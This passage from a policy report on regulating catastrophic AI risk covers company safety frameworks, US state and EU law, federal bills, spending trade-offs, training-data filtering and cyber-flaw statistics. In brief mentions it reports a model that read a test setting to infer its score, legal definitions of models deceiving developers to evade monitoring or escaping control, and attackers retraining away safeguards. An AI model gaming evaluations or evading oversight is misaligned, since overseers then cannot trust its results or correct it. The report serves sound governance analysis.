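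The events of 2026 support this prediction only in part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since its previous report to the thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons, and the company put three new versions of its policy into effect in the ten weeks from 29 April. Yet it later declared the revised research threshold met. While Astra was still waiting for release, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework, but it applied the existing cyber threshold to Astra and concluded that the model had reached it. Neither company redefined its threshold to avoid an awkward result. But neither had to give up releasing a model, so these cases don't show what a company would do if following its rule meant giving up a release.

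Competition could also weaken the rules. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for this is that holding back one model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company measures its risk against the others', the risk they all accept can gradually rise. Ten successive releases that each raised the risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6, even though no single increase looked large.

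### The reply that fixed rules go out of date

OpenAI and Anthropic say nobody knows enough yet to write permanent rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document", and Anthropic argues that governance of these risks should be "iterative".

Companies have a good case for keeping the freedom to revise their safety rules, because a company bound to its 2023 rules would be running obsolete tests and monitoring the wrong places. OpenAI has retired several of its tests because models reached the top scores. It retired another after finding that early versions of a model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools.

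This justifies changing the tests and safeguards more readily than changing the level of danger that triggers them. A better test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon leaves the threshold where it was, but raising the amount of help that counts as dangerous needs a separate argument about risk.

Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy with the changes marked, which helps. Companies could go further by judging the next model under both the old wording and the new, and publishing both results. This would take little extra work, since the evidence would mostly be the same, and would make it much harder to move a threshold just as a particular model was about to cross it. But a company could still drop the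 practice, or the whole policy, whenever it chose.

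## What the law treats as a catastrophic capability

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. All three laws use the same definition of catastrophe, which describes a discrete danger.

### California's definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's unofficial copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an advanced model will materially contribute to serious harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

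- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's threshold is much lower than the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. A poisoning that seriously injured 51 people could meet it. An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

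The cyberattack clause might not apply if a criminal has a model write an exploit and then runs the attack himself, even if the attack does a billion dollars of damage, because a person has supervised it. Help with a biological weapon counts however closely a person directs the model. Anthropic did not distinguish between supervised and unsupervised attacks when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, partly because of what the model could do at a user's direction.

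The law excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model gives it too. The law also excludes lawful federal activity, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

The word "foreseeable" is hard to apply to a latent capability. A developer could argue that nobody can foresee harm from an ability nobody knows about. The reply would be that the general kind of ability was foreseeable, since the statute itself lists weapons, hacking and loss of control. That reply works for a hidden skill in virology but less well for a danger that nobody has listed.

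### What the state laws require

All three state laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later training by the developer. The heavier duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds cover the companies most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, but not a small company that reaches it later and more cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the text of its statute and told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year.

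Each of the three requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. None of the three prescribes a test, so a company that honestly described rather thin testing might comply.

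The ten subjects also leave out any search for dangers nobody has named, which most companies' policies neglect too. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear when a company has broken its own framework under SB 53. Companies have some reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague promises are harder to break.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Developers must file a statement of who owns them before developing or operating a covered model in the state.

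Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, have access to unredacted documents, and report whether the developer substantially complied with the law. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

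An audit of this kind can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without establishing that those tests were good enough to find a hidden capability.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers that sell such models in the EU must evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by signing the voluntary code of practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

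The code specifies four risks (weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation), none of which depends on a single incident or a count of deaths. Developers must also model each risk and estimate its size. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the "state of the art" methods it requires. A developer could therefore satisfy this duty with a method like SaferAI's six steps or a much cruder one, and the AI Office would have no agreed standard for rejecting the cruder one.

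| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside testing, with exceptions |
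| Power to stop a release | None | Only over a missing ownership statement | Only over a missing ownership statement | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

In all three states, the developer must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

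No state official can block a model for being too dangerous. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them. The comparison fits the statute, but the danger differs from that of a bad investment because most of the people an epidemic would kill would not be the model's buyers.

The fines are also small. A million dollars is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, and the penalty for operating without an ownership statement in New York or Illinois is $1,000 a day. The European maximum for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales would be $300 million. The state laws probably work more through publicity and the risk that a false public statement will be used in other lawsuits.

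### A dangerous ability found before release

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a large developer finds that its newest model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Only the company's staff use the model, they work in California, New York and Illinois, and nobody has misused it. The company sent the states its latest reports the day before, and it plans to sell the model in Europe, where it has signed the code.

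Discovering the hidden capability is not a "critical safety incident" in any of the three states, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline applies. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control. If no harm has occurred, an incident qualifies only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

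| Law | Soon after the discovery | Next report to government | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Follow the company's own framework | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, by about the end of April | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| New York | Same | Same, unless the state has agreed to another schedule | Same |
| Illinois | No framework required until 2028 | Probably the same | Probably the same |
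| European Union | Assess the risk, and continue only if the company judges it acceptable | No fixed date for this discovery | Send a full risk report to the AI Office |

The Illinois entries are uncertain. The statute gives no separate start date for the internal-use summaries or the release reports, so both requirements seem to begin with the rest of the law in January 2027. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes only the ownership statement and the whistleblower rules as starting then.

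The European entries depend on the company's plan to sell the model. If the company used the model only for internal research, the AI Act would mostly not apply, because its duties cover models placed on the EU market.

Even the April summaries might not be very informative. They must cover the risk from internal use, which could be small if only a few vetted employees can access the model, but they don't have to describe what would happen if somebody published the weights. The states must keep the summaries confidential. In California, the company can also choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, whereas in New York the state's office has to agree to the new schedule.

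Three months between summaries is a long time at the current pace of AI development. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it, so both events could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. OpenAI announced its finding anyway, but a more secretive company would not have had to.

An employee could tell the authorities sooner. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none. Both California and Illinois require an anonymous channel for internal complaints, with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's channel as going beyond California's law.

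Discovering a catastrophic capability does not itself trigger a prompt report, which is odd given that the legislatures of both California and New York say in their findings that incident reporting will help the government if dangerous advanced capabilities emerge. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California's drafters originally defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but then folded that definition into "catastrophic risk" and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

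A simple remedy would be to require companies to report confidentially within 72 hours of finding that a model has reached one of their own capability thresholds, or that they can no longer rule this out. New York's office may be able to require this without new legislation, since it can consider additional reporting requirements that serve the act's purpose. But companies could avoid reporting by testing less or setting their thresholds higher, so the duty to report would have to come with a minimum standard for testing.

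### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which is law, as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It has changed considerably since July, when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July version would have allowed emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. It would also have barred states from placing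 new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risk. The revised bill drops that bar and has lost its original Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It is the proposal most clearly suited to the invented case, because the evaluators might find the dangerous ability before most of the staff had access to the model. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

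Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, and President Trump could still veto whatever passes.

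### The White House accord

The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. An executive order in June 2026 gave the government 30 days of access to certain models before release and expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect formalising what the administration already does, so voluntary commitments and licensing may differ less in practice than they seem to.

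Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards will require.

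The accord would bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but it is voluntary, and a company that hired a weak auditor would at most be breaking a promise. The Illinois law will let a developer comply through a federal standard only if that standard requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's.

### Harm that no single incident causes

The state definitions leave out most of the harms that worry Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy would not qualify, however large the eventual harm, because it is not a single incident. The single-incident test can also miss harms that are easy to count. If three people separately used the same model to make a nerve agent and each killed 20 people, no incident would meet the threshold, although 60 people would have died in total.

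Theft is harder to classify. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, for a total of $1.2 billion. A prosecutor could call this one automated campaign, while the developer could call it 600,000 small crimes. None of the three laws defines "single incident", so a court would have to decide.

Supporters of a narrow definition can reply that it is easier to enforce. An attorney general can count deaths and investigate a particular attack, and a company knows roughly what to test for. A duty to report "harm to society" within 72 hours would be nearly meaningless, because a slow trend has no moment from which to count the 72 hours. The broader European code covers manipulation, but it is much harder to establish how much manipulation is too much than that more than 50 people have died.

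This argument is strongest for incident reports. Most duties in the state laws apply before any incident and require the company to judge what is foreseeable, what is material, and whether it has followed its own framework. These judgements would be difficult under any definition, so the single-incident test makes the laws only somewhat easier to enforce.

Supporters can also argue that other laws cover the remaining harms. All three statutes leave existing legal duties in place, so fraud victims keep any claims they already had, and consumer protection and negligence law still apply to developers. This argument works well when there is an identifiable victim, a recognisable wrong and somebody to sue, but it is weak for gradual disempowerment, where each company may have acted lawfully and each customer may have been satisfied. Illinois also bars its cities from regulating frontier models,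 which removes one way to experiment with broader rules.

Deleting the words "single incident" would not make the definition cover slow harms, because the rest of it still requires a weapon, an unsupervised crime or attack, or an escape from control. Slow harms need a different kind of law, such as one requiring regular reports on how far essential services depend on AI, or the stress tests that Vredenburgh proposes. Lawmakers could add these requirements without changing the narrow definition, which is reasonably well suited to deciding when a developer must alert the authorities.

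## Deciding how much attention and money the danger deserves

Governments, charities and developers have to decide how much to spend on the danger from a latent capability when the same money could reduce harms that people can already see. The AI-assisted epidemic in the earlier example had a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Its expected toll is 200 deaths a year, the same as that of a faulty product that kills 200 people every year.

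Over 50 years the product would kill about 10,000 people. The epidemic would have a 1% chance of happening and would kill a million people if it did, so its expected death toll is also 10,000. At $8.75 million per life, the American figure that Righetti used, eliminating either one would be worth up to $1.75 billion a year.

### Why equal tolls may deserve different treatment

If every death counts the same, the next million dollars is best spent wherever it prevents the most deaths, regardless of which danger causes them. But the rare danger might deserve more than its expected death toll suggests, for a few reasons.

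A million deaths at once could do damage that a million separate deaths would not. Hospitals would fill up, food and power supplies might fail, and governments could fall. If there were a 1% chance that the epidemic set off a wider collapse that killed another 100 million people, the expected toll would double from 200 deaths a year to 400. A virus, unlike a faulty product, also can't be recalled once it is released.

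With the epidemic, people also lose the chance to learn by trial and error. If a regulator orders a new design that halves the deaths from the product, the drop will be obvious within a year or two. But if a new policy halves the chance of the epidemic, nobody will notice, because there would almost certainly have been no epidemic anyway. This is a reason to act early, but it also means a funder could spend money badly for decades without finding out.

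Neglect matters because the first few million dollars spent on a problem usually achieve more than the last few. A danger that has never killed anyone is easier to neglect than a deadly product, whose victims have families who can sue the manufacturer and complain to politicians. But AI companies now do a good deal of work on reducing the risk of biological weapons, so a funder should check what others are spending before assuming that a danger is still neglected.

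### What a test is worth

Another difference is the value of information from testing. Part of the 1-in-5,000 figure reflects uncertainty about whether the model has the capability, estimated at a 20% chance. The model either has it or doesn't, and a good test could help settle which.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a similar example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Early that year, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the chance of a nuclear war, which more observation is unlikely to settle.

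The safeguards in the earlier example cost $400 million a year, stop 90% of attempts, and are worth having if the chance that the model has the capability is above about 5%. If that chance is 20%, the developer should adopt them. A perfect test would have an 80% chance of finding the model harmless, in which case the developer could drop the safeguards. The test would therefore be worth $320 million a year in average savings.

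A test that catches only 70% of real cases would be worth nothing for this decision, because the chance of the capability would still be 7% if the system passed, and the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result. A test that catches 95% would be worth about $245 million a year, after allowing for the cases it misses. It can therefore make sense to spend heavily to improve a mediocre test, or to add a second one that misses different cases.

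### Extreme tails

The example assumes that the epidemic would kill exactly a million people, but it might kill far more. Suppose the toll could be 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion, and the chance of a million deaths is still 1 in 5,000. The expected number of deaths then depends on how quickly the chances fall as the toll rises.

| Each tenfold increase in deaths is | Expected deaths per year | Share due to the billion-death outcome |
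|---|---|---|
| 20 times less likely | 375 | 7% |
| 10 times less likely | 800 | 25% |
| 5 times less likely | 3,000 | 53% |

The three rows disagree only about events that nobody has seen, yet the highest total is eight times the lowest.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes, which people have to estimate from limited data, makes extreme outcomes more likely than a simple estimate would suggest. As outcomes get worse, their probability can then fall more slowly than the harm rises. In Weitzman's model, this leaves no upper limit on what society should be willing to pay to avoid the worst outcomes, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

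Weitzman warned that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the tail may leave out most of the problem, but he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on climate change. Capping the possible loss gives a finite answer, though the answer then depends heavily on the cap. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and about how strongly people want to avoid extreme losses. Even if he is right, an assessor who reports a single figure for expected deaths should also report how much of it comes from the worst outcomes.

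### The objection from invented probabilities

This reasoning seems to let anybody demand money by inventing a terrible danger and giving it a tiny probability. Counting only people alive today at least limits how much they could demand for each danger. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 expected deaths a year, which would justify spending at most $70 million. But somebody could invent a thousand such dangers and ask for $70 billion. Counting everyone who might live in the future removes even the limit for each danger.

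Narayanan and Kapoor also object to far less extreme numbers. They argue that good probabilities come either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

This is a strong objection to setting a budget by multiplying guesses. It is a weaker reason to spend nothing, because that decision also depends on a guess about the risk. Unlike a number made up to win an argument, the 1-in-5,000 figure comes from separate steps, and evidence about any of them could change it. A funder could reasonably insist on a threat model like this and on a measure that would affect at least one of its steps. If a single guess accounts for most of the estimate, the first money should probably go to checking that guess.

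Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turned out to be wrong. Money can be spent on keeping an ability out of a model, restricting who can use it, or strengthening its potential targets, and these options differ a lot in how well they meet that standard.

### Keeping the ability out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop language models from ever learning about biology that could help with weapons. They trained models from scratch, with and without documents on the subject. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

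A program searched every document for suspicious terms. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers removed all the documents it flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. In the milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless, so that stage lost about 5%. The checking took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

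The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, and no better than chance on one of the tests of hazardous biology. The researchers then retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, and the filtered models still failed to learn much of it. Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, and one of those safeguards quickly stopped working when the researchers merely retrained the model on encyclopedia articles.

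This is especially useful for open-weight models, because what a model never learned is also missing from every copy. But having to run 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers may find it harder to get good training data. The data the researchers used, along with its accompanying tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

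The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Retraining a model and also putting the information in its prompt defeated every defence the researchers tried. They tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which is very different from testing whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

Filtering training data works best against a danger that was identified before training and depends on knowledge found in a small share of documents. It would not have prevented Mythos Preview from learning to hack if, as Anthropic says, that skill came from general improvement in programming and reasoning. It also does little against a danger nobody has thought of, because nobody would know what to remove.

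### Restricting access

A developer that discovers an ability after training can still limit who uses it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such limits delay wider access by a few months at most, because open models are only that far behind the best closed ones.

Restricting access to a dangerous model can be worth the expense even if it delays attackers by only a few months. In the biological example, a model known to have the capability causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, so keeping it from attackers for six months would avoid about 500. Screening DNA orders well enough to halve an attacker's chance of success would avoid 500 expected deaths every year. If the screening takes six months to set up, restricting access protects people in the meantime. Restricting access is most valuable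 when someone uses the delay to build a defence.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences first. They call this approach *resilience*, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Their argument starts from the fact that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone planning to steal passwords may ask a model to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive email, just as a marketer would. Controls on the model strict enough to stop the thief would also block the marketer. Email filters and browser warnings act where the attack happens, and they also stop attacks written without a model.

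They also think that limits on who can have a capability are brittle. The methods for building AI models are widely known and keep getting cheaper, so governments would have to impose ever harsher restrictions to keep the limits working. One theft of a model's weights, or one cheaper way to train a model, could make the limits fail suddenly, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

Restrictions can hurt defenders too. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, have found flaws on a scale people can't match. Anyone could use them, including attackers, but they became mainly defensive because software makers could run them first and fix the flaws they found. Restrictions also concentrate power in a few companies and let fewer outsiders study the models.

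The case for resilience is strongest when the capability is hidden. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI differs from earlier technologies partly because it can develop abilities unknown even to its developers. He thought this could justify extraordinary regulation. But a developer can't restrict an ability it hasn't noticed, whereas a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whichever model helped the attacker. Better defences against epidemics and hackers would also be useful if AI never made either threat worse, so they are worth funding even if the estimates of AI risk are badly wrong.

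Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition may not be easy, because attackers can adopt a new tool much faster than large organisations can. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient work that resilience needs, such as funding many local defences and coordinating different agencies. This is a serious practical weakness, because resilience depends on that work.

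### Attacks that outpace defence

The main reply is that some attacks move faster than any defence that starts after them. Suppose an epidemic doubles every four days and nothing slows it. It would grow about 33-million-fold in 100 days, which would be an extremely short time to develop a new vaccine. Masks, better ventilation and early detection could slow it, and these are also forms of resilience. But people would have to pay for these measures beforehand, and the measures would have to work the first time.

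Kapoor and Narayanan would try to stop a biological attack earlier, by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. They point out that an attacker also needs equipment and practical skill. The evidence on how far AI can supply that skill is mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that current models could guide users through technical steps needed to develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit.

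If practical skill stops being an obstacle, defence depends more on screening. But screening can also be brittle, because an attacker would need to find only one supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

For a danger like this, it seems best to restrict access while building defences. Kapoor and Narayanan might not object much, since they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They mainly object to restrictions that are meant to last.

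### Software flaws in 2026

Cyber security is the best test of the argument so far, because people count both the flaws and the attacks. A public catalogue gives each newly reported software flaw a CVE number. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives one count of new entries as 48,150 for all of 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 by 14 November. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 the day before, and one of its researchers attributed most of the increase to searches with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions changes in how people report flaws. It cites a forecast of about 66,000 for the year, already revised upward, so the increase surprised even specialists.

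Attackers have used only a small share of these flaws. According to VulnCheck's figures in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the number of flaws recorded in the first half of 2026 was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number newly known to be exploited rose only 10%, to 495. That was 1.4% of the number recorded, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the rise in discoveries did not bring an equal rise in attacks.

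In November VulnCheck still put the share of flaws that are exploited at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws is growing fast, a steady share means the number exploited is growing fast too. If the figure is up to date, it implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, or roughly 200 a month since June compared with about 80 a month before.

Google's researchers also found an increase, using a much narrower count. They counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). That is about two-thirds more per month.

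Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. In the first half of 2026, the median delay between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Many flaws published this autumn are therefore too recent to show up in the figures.

Fixing flaws has also been much slower than finding them. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May, when the company had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes. Although the share fixed rose from 6% to 12%, the number still open grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

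These figures are rough. Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they normally get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* also found many discrepancies in Anthropic's published data about Project Glasswing. But the shortage of people to fix flaws seems real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

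Large companies have coped better. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But volunteers who maintain free software can't hire more engineers. The next dollar in this field would therefore probably do more good spent on repairs than on more searching.

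The figures can't show whether resilience is better than restriction, because both were in use. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their models' strongest hacking abilities away from most users, which may partly explain why attacks did not rise faster. Epoch AI expected that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A better test will come when open-weight models with the same skill are in common use.

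The figures are even weaker evidence about the danger of a single catastrophic attack. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of the year were in website content management systems, such as WordPress plugins. One flaw in the controls of a power grid could matter more than all of these. The count is therefore useful evidence about the cumulative danger from ordinary attacks, but an assessor shouldn't use it to dismiss the danger of a single catastrophic one.

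### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Attention, like money, is limited. *AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about existential risk divert attention from immediate problems, such as who gains and who loses from AI. A 2023 editorial in Nature made much the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the discussion takes no attention away from immediate problems.

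Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various dangers.

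Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in all groups thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

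This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public worry less about other things. It doesn't show what happens in a parliament with time for one AI bill, or in a company that can hire only ten more safety researchers, where time or money spent on one danger can't be spent on another.

### Dangers that are not famous

A list of well-known catastrophes may draw money away from other dangers. Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) that this has happened with terrorism. AI companies have hired many specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but have done much less about guns and explosives, which already kill thousands every year. He cites the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, which police called the first known case of someone using ChatGPT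 to build an explosive device.

This is hard to dismiss because, if ordinary terrorist attacks kill 5,000 people a year, AI would need to make them only 4% deadlier to add 200 deaths, the same as the epidemic's expected toll. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

The two don't necessarily deserve equal budgets, though, because police and intelligence agencies already spend a great deal on ordinary terrorism. One of Brobst's remedies, stronger safeguards on translating weapons manuals, also runs into the difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because many people have innocent reasons to translate a technical manual. But he is surely right to ask companies to consider how likely an attack is, as well as how bad it would be.

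The American government made this kind of mistake before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senior officials were so preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq that they discounted the threat from al-Qaeda, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Experts, not just newspaper readers, can make this mistake, though one case isn't enough to tell how common it is.

Stephen Casper, who also worked on the data-filtering experiments, co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which takes a different approach. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what led to it. This one examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major attack. It ends with two imagined attacks and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may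 occur.

Predictions like these could show whether attention went to the right places. If few of them match how the first major attack happens, funders will have a strong reason to rethink what they pay for. But nobody can fully check the predictions until an attack happens, and they concern how it would happen rather than how likely it is. The pre-mortem also covers only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which are already the most famous dangers. It leaves out a truck bomb built with a chatbot's help, as well as any danger that nobody has named.

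A funder could allow for this by reserving part of its budget, perhaps a tenth, for dangers that nobody has listed. Some of that money could pay specialists to explore new models without a fixed target. The rest could go towards defences that work against many kinds of attack, such as backup power for hospitals. These defences would still be useful if the specialists found nothing.
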